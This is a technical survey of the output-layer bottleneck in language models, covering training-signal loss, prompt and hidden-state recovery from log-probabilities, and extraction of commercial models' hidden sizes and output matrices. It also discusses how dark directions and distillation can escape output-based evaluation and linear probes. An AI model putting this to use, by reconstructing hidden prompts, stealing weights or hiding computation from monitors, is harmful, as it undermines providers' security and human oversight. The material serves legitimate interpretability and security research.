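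However, training can change the logits only by changing W and the layers that compute h. It computes how h should change by multiplying the error by the transpose of W, which reduces V numbers to d.

For example, in the four-token model, suppose h = (1, 0) and the text continues with D. The errors are then +0.53 for A, +0.20 for B, +0.07 for C and −0.80 for D, so the direct correction would mostly raise D and lower A. But D's row in W is all zeros, so its error disappears in the multiplication. The other three errors move h by (−0.46, −0.12). A full step raises D's probability from 20% to 23% but more than doubles C's, from 7% to 16%, although C was not the next token.

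In this example, the part of the error that disappears is 94% as long as the whole error, and the part that survives is 34% as long. These add up to more than 100% because the two parts are perpendicular, like the shorter sides of a right triangle whose longest side is the whole error. By the same calculation, the losses of 95% to 99% that Godey and Artzi measured leave a surviving part about 14% to 31% as long as the original error, not 1% to 5%. They measured these losses on web text, using models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families.

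Most of that loss follows from the shape of W. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi report that a trained output layer loses about as much of the signal as a random matrix of the same shape. A random matrix with d = 4,096 and V = 128,256 would lose about 98%. A better choice of directions could preserve more, since fewer than 1,000 can capture 70% of the signal in Pythia-1B, but training does not seem to find one.

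The lost 95% consists of changes to the logits that no movement of h could have produced with the same W. The remaining d numbers give the exact direction in which a small movement of h improves the prediction fastest. W still receives the full error, because training adjusts each token's row using that token's own error. The loss therefore doesn't mean that training wastes 95% of the text, but only experiments can show how much the filtering slows learning.

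### Evidence from small models

The first evidence came from small models that got worse late in training, a problem called saturation. Godey and colleagues studied it in 2024 using the Pythia models, whose developers had published many checkpoints from each training run. In models of up to 410 million parameters, the error on the training data began to rise near the end of training. The best checkpoint of Pythia-160M scored 79.6% on SciQ, a science question test, and the final one scored 73.4%.

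At about the same time, the output layers of the models with fewer than 410 million parameters changed abruptly. Their singular values had gradually become more equal, but then one grew much larger than the rest. Larger models did not show this pattern. Godey and colleagues concluded that hidden sizes below about 1,000 caused the saturation. But the smaller Pythia models also have fewer parameters, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of hidden size from the effects of other differences between the models.

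For *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi trained eight models that differed only in the rank of the output layer, using 11 billion tokens of educational web text. Each model had about 2 billion parameters, with the same six-layer network, 4,096 hidden coordinates and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. To limit the rank, they built W as the product of two narrower matrices. One mapped h to between 32 and 4,096 numbers, depending on the model, and the other mapped those numbers to the logits.

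| Rank of the output layer | Average accuracy on six benchmarks | Perplexity on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0% | 407 |
| 64 | 45.2% | 130 |
| 128 | 46.3% | 73 |
| 256 | 49.1% | 48 |
| 512 | 49.2% | 43 |
| 1,024 | 50.4% | 38 |
| 2,048 | 50.5% | 38 |
| 4,096 | 50.8% | 37 |

LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage, and a lower perplexity means a better prediction. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss after 700 million tokens, a sixteenth of the training text. Raising the rank to 1,024 gave most of the benefit, which agrees with the threshold from 2024. Above that rank, the benchmark gains are small enough to be partly chance, and at an earlier point in training the rank-2,048 model scored slightly higher than the rank-4,096 model. The loss on held-out text still improved with each increase in rank.

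Today's large models have hidden sizes well above 1,000, in the range where this experiment found small gains. But their vocabularies are several times larger than the experiment's 49,152 tokens, and the experiment did not vary vocabulary size. The experiment also can't show why a low rank hurts, because an output layer of rank 32 both rules out more distributions and filters the training signal more heavily.

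### A language that models can express but fail to learn

To separate the two effects, Godey and Artzi invented SpamLang, a language in which every text repeats a single randomly chosen symbol. After the first symbol, the right prediction is always the same symbol again. By the circle construction, two hidden coordinates are enough to make that prediction with a probability as close to 100% as desired, however many symbols the language has.

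Godey and Artzi trained a model with 576 hidden coordinates on 41 million tokens of SpamLang, using vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. The model learned the small vocabularies well. With a vocabulary of 32,768, more than half of the symbols in a sample text were wrong, and with 131,072, the sample never repeated the first symbol. None of the learning rates they tried fixed the largest case. Since suitable weights exist for every vocabulary size, the failure must come from training.

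The filtered training signal may not be the only cause of this effect. Godey and Artzi stress that each symbol occurred about 300 times even in the largest vocabulary. But each text was 64 tokens long, so those occurrences came from only about five texts per symbol, compared with about 625 in the smallest vocabulary. A larger vocabulary therefore also gave the model far fewer separate examples for learning each symbol's row in W.

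Godey and Artzi's later work with copying models addresses this only in part. They repeated the experiment with up to 512,000 symbols, and an ordinary model reached only 34% accuracy at that maximum. A model with the same hidden size that could also copy earlier tokens solved the task at every number of symbols tested. This is to be expected, because SpamLang requires only copying, and a copied symbol does not need a well-trained row in W.

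Two further tests suggest more clearly that copying helps mainly by giving the network a less filtered training signal. When Godey and Artzi kept the copying component but stopped its error signal from reaching the rest of the network, most of the component's benefit disappeared. They also trained models that read text as single bytes. These models have a vocabulary of 257, which is smaller than the hidden size, so the output layer has no bottleneck. Adding the copying component to them brought no improvement.

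No simple fix has worked so far. Godey and Artzi tried pushing W toward perpendicular directions, penalizing updates that differed from the full error signal, and backpropagating the error through a different matrix, but all three methods slowed training.

### Cannot express, or has not learned?

A model can give the wrong probabilities for three reasons. The rank may be too low for any output matrix to give the right ones in every context. The rank may be high enough, but the W learned in training may not allow them. Or W may allow them, but the layers before it fail to compute the right h.

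The four-token model shows the difference between the first two. Its original W caps token D's probability at 25%, but another rank-2 W, with its rows at the corners of a square, does not. The cap comes from the particular matrix, and retraining could remove it without adding a coordinate. In Izzo's sample, where a free fit of rank 2,560 beat the trained models, the errors likewise came mostly from what the models had learned.

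Someone who has W can check whether it is what prevents the model from producing a desired distribution. They search for the h whose output has the lowest KL divergence from that distribution. Any local minimum of this divergence is also a global minimum, so the search can't settle on a worse h. If even the best h gives a poor match, no prompt can produce the desired distribution unless W changes. If the best h gives a good match, the problem is in the earlier layers.

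The model's answers alone cannot settle this, because they come only from vectors h that the network computed, and the question is about vectors it did not compute. A SpamLang model that could repeat a symbol but doesn't produces the same kind of evidence as one whose output matrix makes repetition impossible. Testing more prompts adds more computed vectors but does not show what W would do with the others. An outsider would first have to reconstruct the set of possible logits from many full lists of log-probabilities, then run the same search on that set.

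Even if the search finds a suitable h, the tester does not know whether some untested prompt would lead the network to compute it. A different prompt or a little more training might produce an answer that never appeared in testing. A safety evaluator who has only seen a model fail at a dangerous task therefore cannot attribute the failure to the output layer or assume the model will keep failing.

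## What can be recovered from a model's full log-probabilities?

Full log-probabilities usually determine the final hidden state h, so the low rank of the output layer hides very little of it. The rank restricts which lists of V log-probabilities can occur, because each list is computed from only the d entries of h. But V known values are more than enough to solve for those d entries.

In the four-token example, h = (x, y) gives the logits (x, y, −x−y, 0), and log-probabilities preserve the differences between logits. Therefore

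log(pA/pD) = x and log(pB/pD) = y.

At h = (1, 0), the log-probabilities of A, B and D are −0.63, −1.63 and −1.63. Subtracting D's value from the other two gives 1 and 0, which are the coordinates of h.

This works unless some change in h shifts every logit by the same amount, because such a shift leaves the softmax output unchanged. For example, if the four rows of W were (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (2, 1), the matrix would still have rank 2, but raising y would raise all four logits equally, so only x could be recovered from the outputs. One can rule this out by subtracting the average row of W from every row and checking that the d columns are still independent. If they are, different hidden states always give different distributions.

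### Recovering the state without the weights

Someone who knows W can solve for h directly. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) prove that someone without W can still obtain h multiplied by a fixed d-by-d matrix, by taking d + 1 log-probabilities and subtracting one of them from the other d. If that matrix is invertible, the resulting d numbers contain all the information in h.

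With tokens A, B and C, for example, the two differences are log(pA/pC) = 2x + y and log(pB/pC) = x + 2y. For h = (1, 0), the outsider gets (2, 1). Without knowing W, they cannot convert this back to (1, 0) or measure the true angles or distances between states, but they can tell when two prompts lead to the same state or when one state is the average of two others.

They can also train a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, on these d numbers. It can detect any property that a linear probe could detect from h, because its weights can compensate for the unknown matrix. For a model with d = 4,096 and V = 128,256, the outsider needs 4,097 log-probabilities per step, about 3% of the full list.

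The choice of tokens matters. If the example had a fifth token E with the row (0.5, 0), the tokens A, D and E would give x and 0.5x but no information about y. Nazir and colleagues found that their method worked better with d + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first d in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first tokens had nearly dependent rows.

### How much the state reveals about the prompt

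To measure how much information these vectors carry, Nazir and colleagues trained a second language model to reconstruct a hidden prompt from them. The table compares how often this model recovered the whole prompt exactly with the results of an earlier method that uses only the text of the answers.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 Chat, text only | Llama 2 Chat, 1 step | Llama 2 Chat, 32 steps | Llama 3 Instruct, 32 steps |
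|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training prompts | 21% | 24% | 45% | 33% |
| Requests for code | 17% | 3% | 57% | 22% |
| Conversations about helpfulness and harm | 1% | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Each step is one token of the answer. Later steps help because some parts of a prompt affect the predictions only once the answer reaches them. As the theorem predicts, reconstructions from a single step were about as good as those from an older method that used all V log-probabilities.

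These rates are lower bounds on what can be recovered from the outputs, because a better reconstruction model might recover more. They also count only exact matches, which leaves out partial successes. For Llama 2 Chat on the conversations about helpfulness and harm, only 10% of the prompts matched exactly, but the score for overlap between the recovered and true tokens was 62%. Nazir and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's more thorough training as an assistant makes its prompts harder to recover, but they did not test this.

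### Do different prompts always give different states?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the last token's hidden state almost always identifies the whole prompt. Parts of a transformer do discard information. Normalization, for instance, discards a vector's length, but this would make two prompts indistinguishable only if their vectors pointed in exactly the same direction. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) likewise describes a transformer as invertible for the inputs that actual text produces, though not for arbitrary vectors.

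In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two prompts and treat the squared distance between the prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of landing on the set where the distance is zero, and the researchers show that gradient descent does not move the weights onto it.

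The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and does not establish how far apart the states are. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances between the states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in several models. They found no pair closer than one millionth, their threshold for counting two states as identical. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and again found no identical pairs. Rounding the weights to four or eight bits did not produce any either.

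On a real computer, some prompts must still share the same state h, because there are more possible prompts than values of h. If a model stores each of 4,096 coordinates in 16 bits, h can take at most 2^65,536 values. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the number of possible prompts exceeds that at a length of about 3,900 tokens. Nearly all prompts of that length are random strings that nobody would type.

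Duplicate rows are another exception. Nikolaou and colleagues note that swapping two tokens with identical input vectors in a prompt doesn't change what the model computes, and they say such identical vectors would take deliberate engineering. But Pappalardo found exact duplicates among the output rows of Qwen2.5-1.5B. In a model that also uses W for its input vectors, such duplicates would make the tokens interchangeable in prompts. This matters little if the tokens never occur in ordinary text.

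A prompt almost always determines a unique h, and h usually determines a unique distribution, so one full list of log-probabilities identifies the prompt in principle. Recovering the prompt from that list is much harder. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts exactly, including all 100 of their 20-token test prompts for GPT-2 Small, but they used the hidden states at every position in the text. They leave recovery from the last state alone to future work.

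### What outsiders have learned about commercial models

The rank limit makes a secret model's hidden size, d, easy to discover from a large enough collection of full outputs. The rank of the logits stops growing at d, however many texts they cover. Rounding errors keep the singular values after the first d slightly above zero, so researchers look for a sharp drop instead of exact zeros.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tried this on six open models. For five of them, the hidden size they recovered was within about one of the true value. The exception was GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 coordinates but effectively use only 757 dimensions. They then studied five commercial models with OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI confirmed all five results. The hidden sizes were 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002.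 OpenAI asked them not to publish the sizes of the other two models, both versions of gpt-3.5-turbo.

Carlini and colleagues also recovered the whole output matrices of ada and babbage, up to an unknown d-by-d linear map, for less than $20. They saw no way to extend the method to earlier layers, because those layers are not linear.

Finlayson and colleagues independently collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024 for *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. The singular values of these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the model's true embedding size was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only increase the measured rank. This is plausible, but the published results do not confirm it.

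The set of possible outputs also identifies a model. In the same paper, Finlayson and colleagues showed that an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M fit that checkpoint's set but not the sets of the checkpoints just before and after it. They proposed using this test to detect a provider's unannounced updates.

| Change between two dates | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| No change in the log-probabilities | No update |
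| Different log-probabilities, same set of possible outputs | A new hidden prompt, or retraining that left W alone |
| A low-rank change in the set | LoRA, a cheap form of retraining that adds a low-rank matrix to the weights |
| A completely different set | Retraining of the full model |

The paper leaves a practical test for LoRA updates to future work. Small differences in log-probabilities may not mean that the model has changed, since OpenAI's interface sometimes gave slightly different values for the same request, perhaps because different machines had answered it. With enough access, a safety evaluator could use such checks to tell whether a provider still serves the model they tested, but not whether an update made the model more dangerous.

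A provider that wanted to pass off one model as another could adjust its outputs to fit the other model's set. Normalization makes this harder. If the example model normalized its hidden state to length √2, with no learned weights, then x² + y² = 2 and every output would satisfy

log(pA/pD)² + log(pB/pD)² = 2.

The outputs generally lie on the surface of an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) whose shape depends on the model's weights. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson and colleagues checked outputs from four open models and a near-final checkpoint of one of them. Each output was several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's surface than to any other model's, so a single full list of log-probabilities was enough to identify the model.

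Finding the surface from outside is much more expensive than finding the hidden size, and takes about 8.4 million outputs for d = 4,096. For a model with 70 billion parameters, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that known methods would cost over $16 million and take thousands of years of computation. They suggest that providers could give the surface's parameters to a trusted third party, which could settle disputes over whether a model had produced a harmful output.

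### What prevents recovery in practice

The main obstacle is getting access to the log-probabilities. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make this kind of recovery harder or more expensive. More recent models often provide no log-probabilities. In January 2026, a user on OpenAI's developer forum reported in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that both models gave log-probabilities with reasoning turned off, but not when the answer had to follow a fixed data format. In March, another user quoted an error message in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* saying that reasoning models do not support them. Code posted in a third thread, *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, gives a maximum of 20 log-probabilities per token. These are users' reports, and providers change their interfaces often.

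Twenty log-probabilities give 19 independent differences, and each difference is one linear equation for h. If d = 4,096, these equations leave 4,077 dimensions of h undetermined, even for someone who knows W. The ranking narrows the possible values of h only somewhat, since every unlisted token must have a lower logit than the twentieth.

Text alone reveals less than the log-probabilities do. If greedy decoding picks A in the four-token example, the reader learns only that y lies between −2x and x. Repeated sampling narrows down the possible values, but only gradually.

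Even full log-probabilities contain rounding errors, which nearly dependent rows can magnify. Suppose a tester uses A, D and a token F with the row (1, 0.01). Only log(pF/pA) = 0.01y gives information about y. If the interface rounds each log-probability to the nearest 0.001, this difference can be off by 0.001, so y can be off by 0.1. Adding B, whose row points along y, would fix this. But if no token's row has much of a component in some direction, choosing different tokens cannot help, so the directions that W amplifies least need separate attention.

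Recovery also goes no further back than h, so it cannot restore the length that normalization removed. The method of Nazir and colleagues requires logits that are linear in h. Some models, such as Gemma 4, apply a nonlinear function to their logits, which an outsider would first have to invert.

### Do models with the same outputs have the same hidden states?

Suppose two models with the same hidden size give identical distributions after every text. Then the differences between tokens' log-probabilities are also the same in both models. In each model, these differences equal a fixed matrix times the hidden state, so Mh = M′h′, where M and h belong to the first model and M′ and h′ to the second. If M is invertible, h = M⁻¹M′h′, so one fixed linear map turns every hidden state of the second model into the corresponding state of the first.

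*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the conditions for this result, which earlier researchers had proved. At least one of the models must have hidden states and output rows that each vary in all d directions. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to models that do not meet these conditions. It covers linear patterns, such as the step from "easy" to "easiest" being parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Under suitable conditions, such a pattern holds either in all models with the same output distributions or in none.

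These results cover only the final hidden state. Two models could give identical outputs everywhere and still compute them differently in earlier layers.

Even this guarantee about the final state does not hold when two models' distributions are only nearly identical. In the version of the four-token model whose rows form a square, A is at (1, 0), B at (0, 1), C at (−1, 0) and D at (0, −1). In each of four contexts, h has length 10 and points at a different token's row, which gives that token a probability of 99.99%. A second model swaps the rows of B and C, and its h points at the same token's row as in the first model in each context.

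In every context, the two models have the same top token, and the KL divergence between them is only about 0.0005. But the first model's states for A and C are opposites, (10, 0) and (−10, 0), while the second model's are perpendicular, (10, 0) and (0, 10). A linear map sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so it can't turn the first model's states into the second's.

The two models differ in the probabilities they give to unlikely tokens. In A's context, the first model gives B a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and C about 1 in 500 million, and the second model reverses them. The two models' log-probabilities for each of these tokens therefore differ by 10. The full lists of log-probabilities would show this immediately, but a few thousand samples would probably contain only A.

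Nielsen and colleagues proved that such pairs can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence. In a simulation, they reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 by lengthening the output rows. A standard measure of linear similarity, which is 1 when a linear map relates the states exactly, never exceeded 0.001.

They also found rearranged states in two image classifiers trained in the same way from different starting points. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The classifiers had almost the same test loss, but the KL divergence between their outputs was 1.13. This example therefore shows that training can rearrange states, but not that it does so in models whose outputs nearly match. In other experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar states, so large language models may be less prone to rearrangement than the theorem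 allows.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) proved in a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, that comparing logits gives a better guarantee. They subtract the average from each model's logits and measure the distance between the two lists. If this distance is small enough on average, a linear map must approximately relate the two models' states. The guarantee weakens if the logits barely vary in some direction.

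A small KL divergence also limits the logit distance if no token's probability is below some minimum τ. The squared distance is then at most 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ cannot exceed 1 in 100,000, so this factor is at least 53 million. The divergence would have to be below about 0.00000002 to guarantee a squared distance of less than 1, which is far too strict to be useful.

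The 2026 paper tested the practical effect through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The teachers classified images of birds, and a linear probe could also read an attribute such as crest color from the teachers' hidden states. Students trained to minimize KL divergence classified the birds at least as well as their teachers. But new probes trained on these students' states identified the attribute only slightly more often than the 3% expected by chance. Students trained to match the teacher's logits kept much more of this information.

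These were image classifiers with ten hidden coordinates, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in language models. But if a safety team distills a model and the copy gives nearly the same answers, the team still cannot assume that its probes will work on the copy, even after retraining them.

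## Which parts of the final hidden state barely affect the output?

Changing the final hidden state in almost any direction has some effect on the output. The output layer amplifies some directions much less than others, but a change along one of these weaker directions can still affect which token comes next.

If the state changes from h to h + δ, the logits change by Wδ. The probabilities stay exactly the same only if Wδ adds the same amount, possibly zero, to every token's logit. Few models have such a nonzero δ, since the full log-probabilities usually determine h.

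A direction that does affect the output may affect it only slightly. Suppose we divide the second column of the four-token W by 100, so that B's row becomes (0, 0.01) and C's becomes (−1, −0.01). With the original W, moving from h = (1, 1) to h = (1, −1) lowers B's probability from 41% to 7%. With the new W, the same move lowers it only from 19.8% to 19.5%. A longer h would magnify the effect, but normalization limits how long h can be. Both matrices have rank 2, so the rank doesn't show how strongly a direction affects the output.

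In a standard transformer, only the output layer uses h. Later predictions depend on the vectors in earlier layers and on the tokens chosen so far. So if W erases part of h, that part cannot influence the current prediction or any later one. Information that affects later predictions but not the current one must be in the earlier layers.

### Dark directions in earlier layers

The vectors in earlier layers have the same d coordinates as the final hidden state, so researchers can also split them along the singular directions of W. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, called the 5% of directions that W amplifies least "dark", by analogy with dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the dark space has 205 directions.

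Experiments on Meta's Llama 2 models suggested that models use the "dark" directions, which barely affect the output, to handle surplus attention. Cancedda had suspected that models keep long-range information in these directions so that it would not disturb the next prediction. An attention head always distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can access, even when none of them is relevant. Models learn to put the surplus on the first token, which then acts as an "attention sink". In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early layer adds a very long and almost entirely dark vector at the first token, which remains until the last few layers remove it.

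Deleting the dark parts of all the vectors made the model's predictions much worse. To test whether the sink explained this, Cancedda swapped the dark parts between different texts, always at the same position. Every text begins with the same special token, so the swap left the sink intact but gave every other token dark parts from the wrong text. The sharp rise in error disappeared, then came back when Cancedda deleted the dark parts from the first token alone. Cancedda concluded that the dark space mainly serves the sink, at least in Llama 2 models without assistant training.

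The swap experiment measured the average error on ordinary text, so a model could do well and still lose an ability that ordinary text seldom requires.

### Copying and using a supplied text

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, looked for such an ability. They made 128 sequences, each with 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. A model can predict the second half only by copying the first. They then swapped the dark parts of the vectors between sequences, four consecutive layers at a time. They restored each vector's original length and left the first token unchanged.

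In Qwen3-8B, this almost eliminated copying. Accuracy on the second half fell by up to 95%, and it was close to zero for every group of four layers starting between layers 4 and 20.

Any serious damage to a model might spoil copying, so the researchers also swapped directions from the middle of W's range. For each group of layers, they chose enough middle directions to raise the model's error on Wikipedia text by the same amount as the dark swap did. The middle swap left Qwen's copying largely intact, although it sometimes involved more than ten times as many directions as the dark swap. In most layers, Qwen still predicted ordinary text better after the dark swap than the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B did.

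A second experiment compared the use of a supplied passage with recall of facts. For the passages, the researchers checked whether the model gave the passage's answer a higher probability than the one it remembered. One passage, for example, named Gyanendra of Nepal instead of Paul Hogan as the actor who played Crocodile Dundee. For recall, they asked yes-or-no questions without a passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan. This time they shuffled the dark parts among the positions of a single text, again leaving out the first token. The table gives the share of examples in which the model preferred the passage's answer or, for recall, the correct one, when they shuffled the dark parts at layers 20 to 23.

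| Test | Qwen3-8B, unchanged | Qwen3-8B, middle shuffled | Qwen3-8B, dark shuffled | Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | Llama-3.1-8B, middle shuffled | Llama-3.1-8B, dark shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 88% | 81% | 22% | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 98% | 99% | 54% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Cities (recall) | 100% | 83% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sports (recall) | 95% | 81% | 93% | 95% | 95% | 94% |
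| Celebrity (recall) | 96% | 80% | 95% | 96% | 96% | 95% |

The Qwen results are strong evidence that the dark space does more than maintain the sink. The recall questions are easy, but they were sensitive enough to detect the damage from shuffling the middle directions, so the dark shuffle was not just a milder disturbance. The remembered answer and an unrelated wrong answer became more likely by almost the same amount, so Qwen did not simply switch from the passage to its memory. This suggests that the model favored any plausible answer.

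The evidence from Llama is weaker. Shuffling the dark directions reduced its copying accuracy less, though still more than shuffling the middle directions did. Its preference for the passage's answer on NQ-Swap fell to 65%, or to 54% when the researchers shuffled layers 16 to 19 instead. In some early layers, shuffling the middle directions hurt its use of the passage more than shuffling the dark ones. Kuleshova and colleagues note that shuffling also disrupts information about each token's position, which could explain part of the damage in both models.

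They also enlarged and shrank the dark parts without moving them. Both models followed the passage more often when the dark parts were enlarged, though in Llama the benefit peaked at a small enlargement and then declined. Shrinking them made both models follow the passage less often. The size of the dark parts also carries some information in unaltered models. The researchers built a detector for answers that a supplied document does not support, which combines the dark share of a vector's length with a measure of how much the model relies on stored knowledge. Given one unsupported and one supported answer, the detector scores the unsupported one higher 58% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and task, compared with 50% for guessing.

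A tester can still detect dark information. The researchers discovered its role because disturbing it changed the models' predictions. A dark component in a middle layer has little direct effect on the logits, but later layers can use it to compute something that W amplifies strongly. How they do so is still unclear, though Kuleshova and colleagues guess that the dark components influence where the attention heads direct their weight.

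In the last layer, no further computation can amplify the dark part. There it accounts for 77% of the hidden state's length in Qwen3-8B and 58% in Llama-3.1-8B, but its contribution to the logits is only 11% and 25% of the length of the full logit vector, respectively. Swapping the dark part in the last four layers still badly damaged both models' predictions.

### How a small change in the logits can change the prediction

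Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, explains how this can happen. Suppose a model reads "She poured the milk into the" and gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of 50% each. We then raise the logit of "cup" by a small amount ε and lower that of "glass" by ε.

Xu measures the change in two ways. The logit distance is the sum of the squared changes in the logits, after subtracting their average, so it equals 2ε² here. The prediction change is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. For small changes, it is approximately

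½ × (p₁(Δz₁ − m)² + p₂(Δz₂ − m)² + … + p_V(Δz_V − m)²),

where Δzᵢ is the change in token i's logit and m is the average change, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In this example, m is zero and the formula gives ε²/2.

With ε = 0.1, "cup" rises to 55% and "glass" falls to 45%, so greedy decoding now always picks "cup". Other changes can move the logits just as far with almost no effect on the prediction:

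| Change in the logits | Logit distance | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|
| Raise "cup" by 0.1, lower "glass" by 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Raise both "cup" and "glass" by 0.1 | about 0.02 | 0 |
| Raise one token by 0.1 and lower another, each with a probability of one in a million | 0.02 | 0.00000001 |

The logit distance counts every token equally, so in a real vocabulary it depends mostly on tokens that have almost no chance of appearing, while the prediction change depends almost entirely on the likely ones. Singular values have the same weakness as the logit distance, because they measure how far a step in some direction moves the whole list of logits. A direction can therefore have a small singular value and still change the relative probability of "cup" and "glass".

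Xu tested whether this happens in practice on ten models without assistant training: seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. Each model processed 1,536 web texts of 128 tokens and predicted the next token. Xu used 512 of the texts to compute an average state. For each of the other 1,024, Xu replaced the dark part of the state with that of the average state, which removed anything in that part specific to the text. For comparison, Xu also made changes of the same length in random directions.

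The dark changes moved the logits only 9% to 29% as far as the random changes did, as their small singular values imply. Yet they changed the prediction several times as much as the random changes in every model, including 3.5 and 4.1 times as much in the two Qwen models. Depending on the model, the dark changes replaced the most probable token in 25% to 48% of the texts, and the random changes did so in 10% to 29%.

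The reason appears to be that the leading candidates differ from each other along dark directions. Xu computed the difference between the rows of W for the two most probable tokens and measured the share of its squared length that lay in the dark space. For a random direction, this share would be 5%. It was several times that for the leading pair, but below 5% for two tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Most of the result is explained by common tokens in general differing more in the dark space, but the leading pair's share was still 1.29 to 1.59 times that of other pairs of common tokens.

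Xu also raised the temperature to 8, which spreads the probability over many more tokens. The effect disappeared, as it should if it depends on a few leading candidates. The dark changes now altered the prediction only 9% to 30% as much as the random ones.

The effect is uneven across texts. The dark change altered the prediction more than the random changes did in only 47% to 68% of texts. The typical text showed almost no extra error in predicting the actual next token, and most of the extra error came from the tenth of texts where it was largest. A tester who tried only a few prompts could easily conclude that the dark space doesn't matter.

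The term "dark" is also rather strong, because the average squared singular value in the dark space of Xu's models is 31% to 41% of the average over all directions. W therefore typically amplifies a dark change a little more than half as much as a random one. Only the Qwen models have nearly invisible directions, two in Qwen3-8B and three in Qwen3-1.7B. They arise because the last normalization, whose learned weights Xu combined with W, multiplies a few coordinates by almost zero. These directions held about 40% of the squared length of Xu's dark changes in those models. Outputs reveal almost nothing about them, but the model has discarded this information rather than using it out of sight.

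Xu's results are compatible with those of Kuleshova and colleagues because the two studies disturbed different layers. The middle-layer experiments show that later layers depend on dark components, and Xu's experiment shows that the final prediction depends on them directly. Some neurons also adjust the model's confidence by writing to the dark space, which changes the scale of the last normalization. Xu ruled out this effect in the main experiment by keeping that scale fixed.

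The experiment was limited to short texts and models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the altered states may never occur naturally. But the result already has a practical use in model compression. Some compression methods delete the directions with the smallest singular values, on the assumption that they matter least. In all ten models, error rose more when Xu removed the lowest 20% of directions from W than when Xu removed a random 20%.

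### Do output tests miss most of the computation?

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, makes the much broader claim that evaluators who use outputs observe "only a structurally narrow slice of what the model is doing", and that the slice shrinks relative to the whole as models grow. Guda calls this "evaluation blindness". It would affect benchmarks, preference ratings and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior.

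Guda starts from the fact that a change δ to the final hidden state moves the logits by Wδ, so a large change can have a small effect if W amplifies it little. Guda then tries to measure how much of the model's internal variation lies close to the output. The study covers 18 models from six families, ten of them with assistant training. The models have 7 billion to 120 billion parameters and hidden sizes from 2,880 to 8,192.

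For each prompt, Guda first removes the part of the vector that points along the predicted token's row in W. Guda then ranks directions by how much the remaining vectors vary along them from prompt to prompt, and divides them into a leading group, a second group, and a remainder that contains over 99% of the directions. Guda calls the leading and second groups, together with the predicted token's direction, the prediction interface.

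To compare the groups, Guda computes an effective width from the variance in each direction, dividing the square of the sum of the variances by the sum of their squares. Four directions with equal variances have an effective width of 4. Two directions with variances of 9 and 1 have an effective width of 100/82, or about 1.2, because 90% of the variance is in one of them.

| Model | Hidden size | Leading group, short answers | Second group, short answers | Remainder, short answers | Leading group, open-ended prompts |
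|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Llama 70B | 8,192 | 4.0 | 9.5 | 36.0 | 10.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 4,096 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 61.1 | 23.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2,880 | 3.2 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 17.4 |

Across the ten models with assistant training, the leading group had an average effective width of 4.0 on short-answer prompts, and this width had no clear relation to hidden size. Guda concludes that larger models have more hidden-state dimensions that barely affect the output, but not a wider interface.

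These widths depend heavily on the prompts. The 224 short-answer prompts are 16 wordings each of 14 questions. The average vectors for 14 questions can differ in at most 13 independent directions, so a small width is expected. On the open-ended prompts, which are 96 different story openings, the average width rose from 4.0 to 13.6. Guda acknowledges that the prompts set the width, so it describes how a model's vectors vary over a particular test set and puts no upper limit on what the output layer can express.

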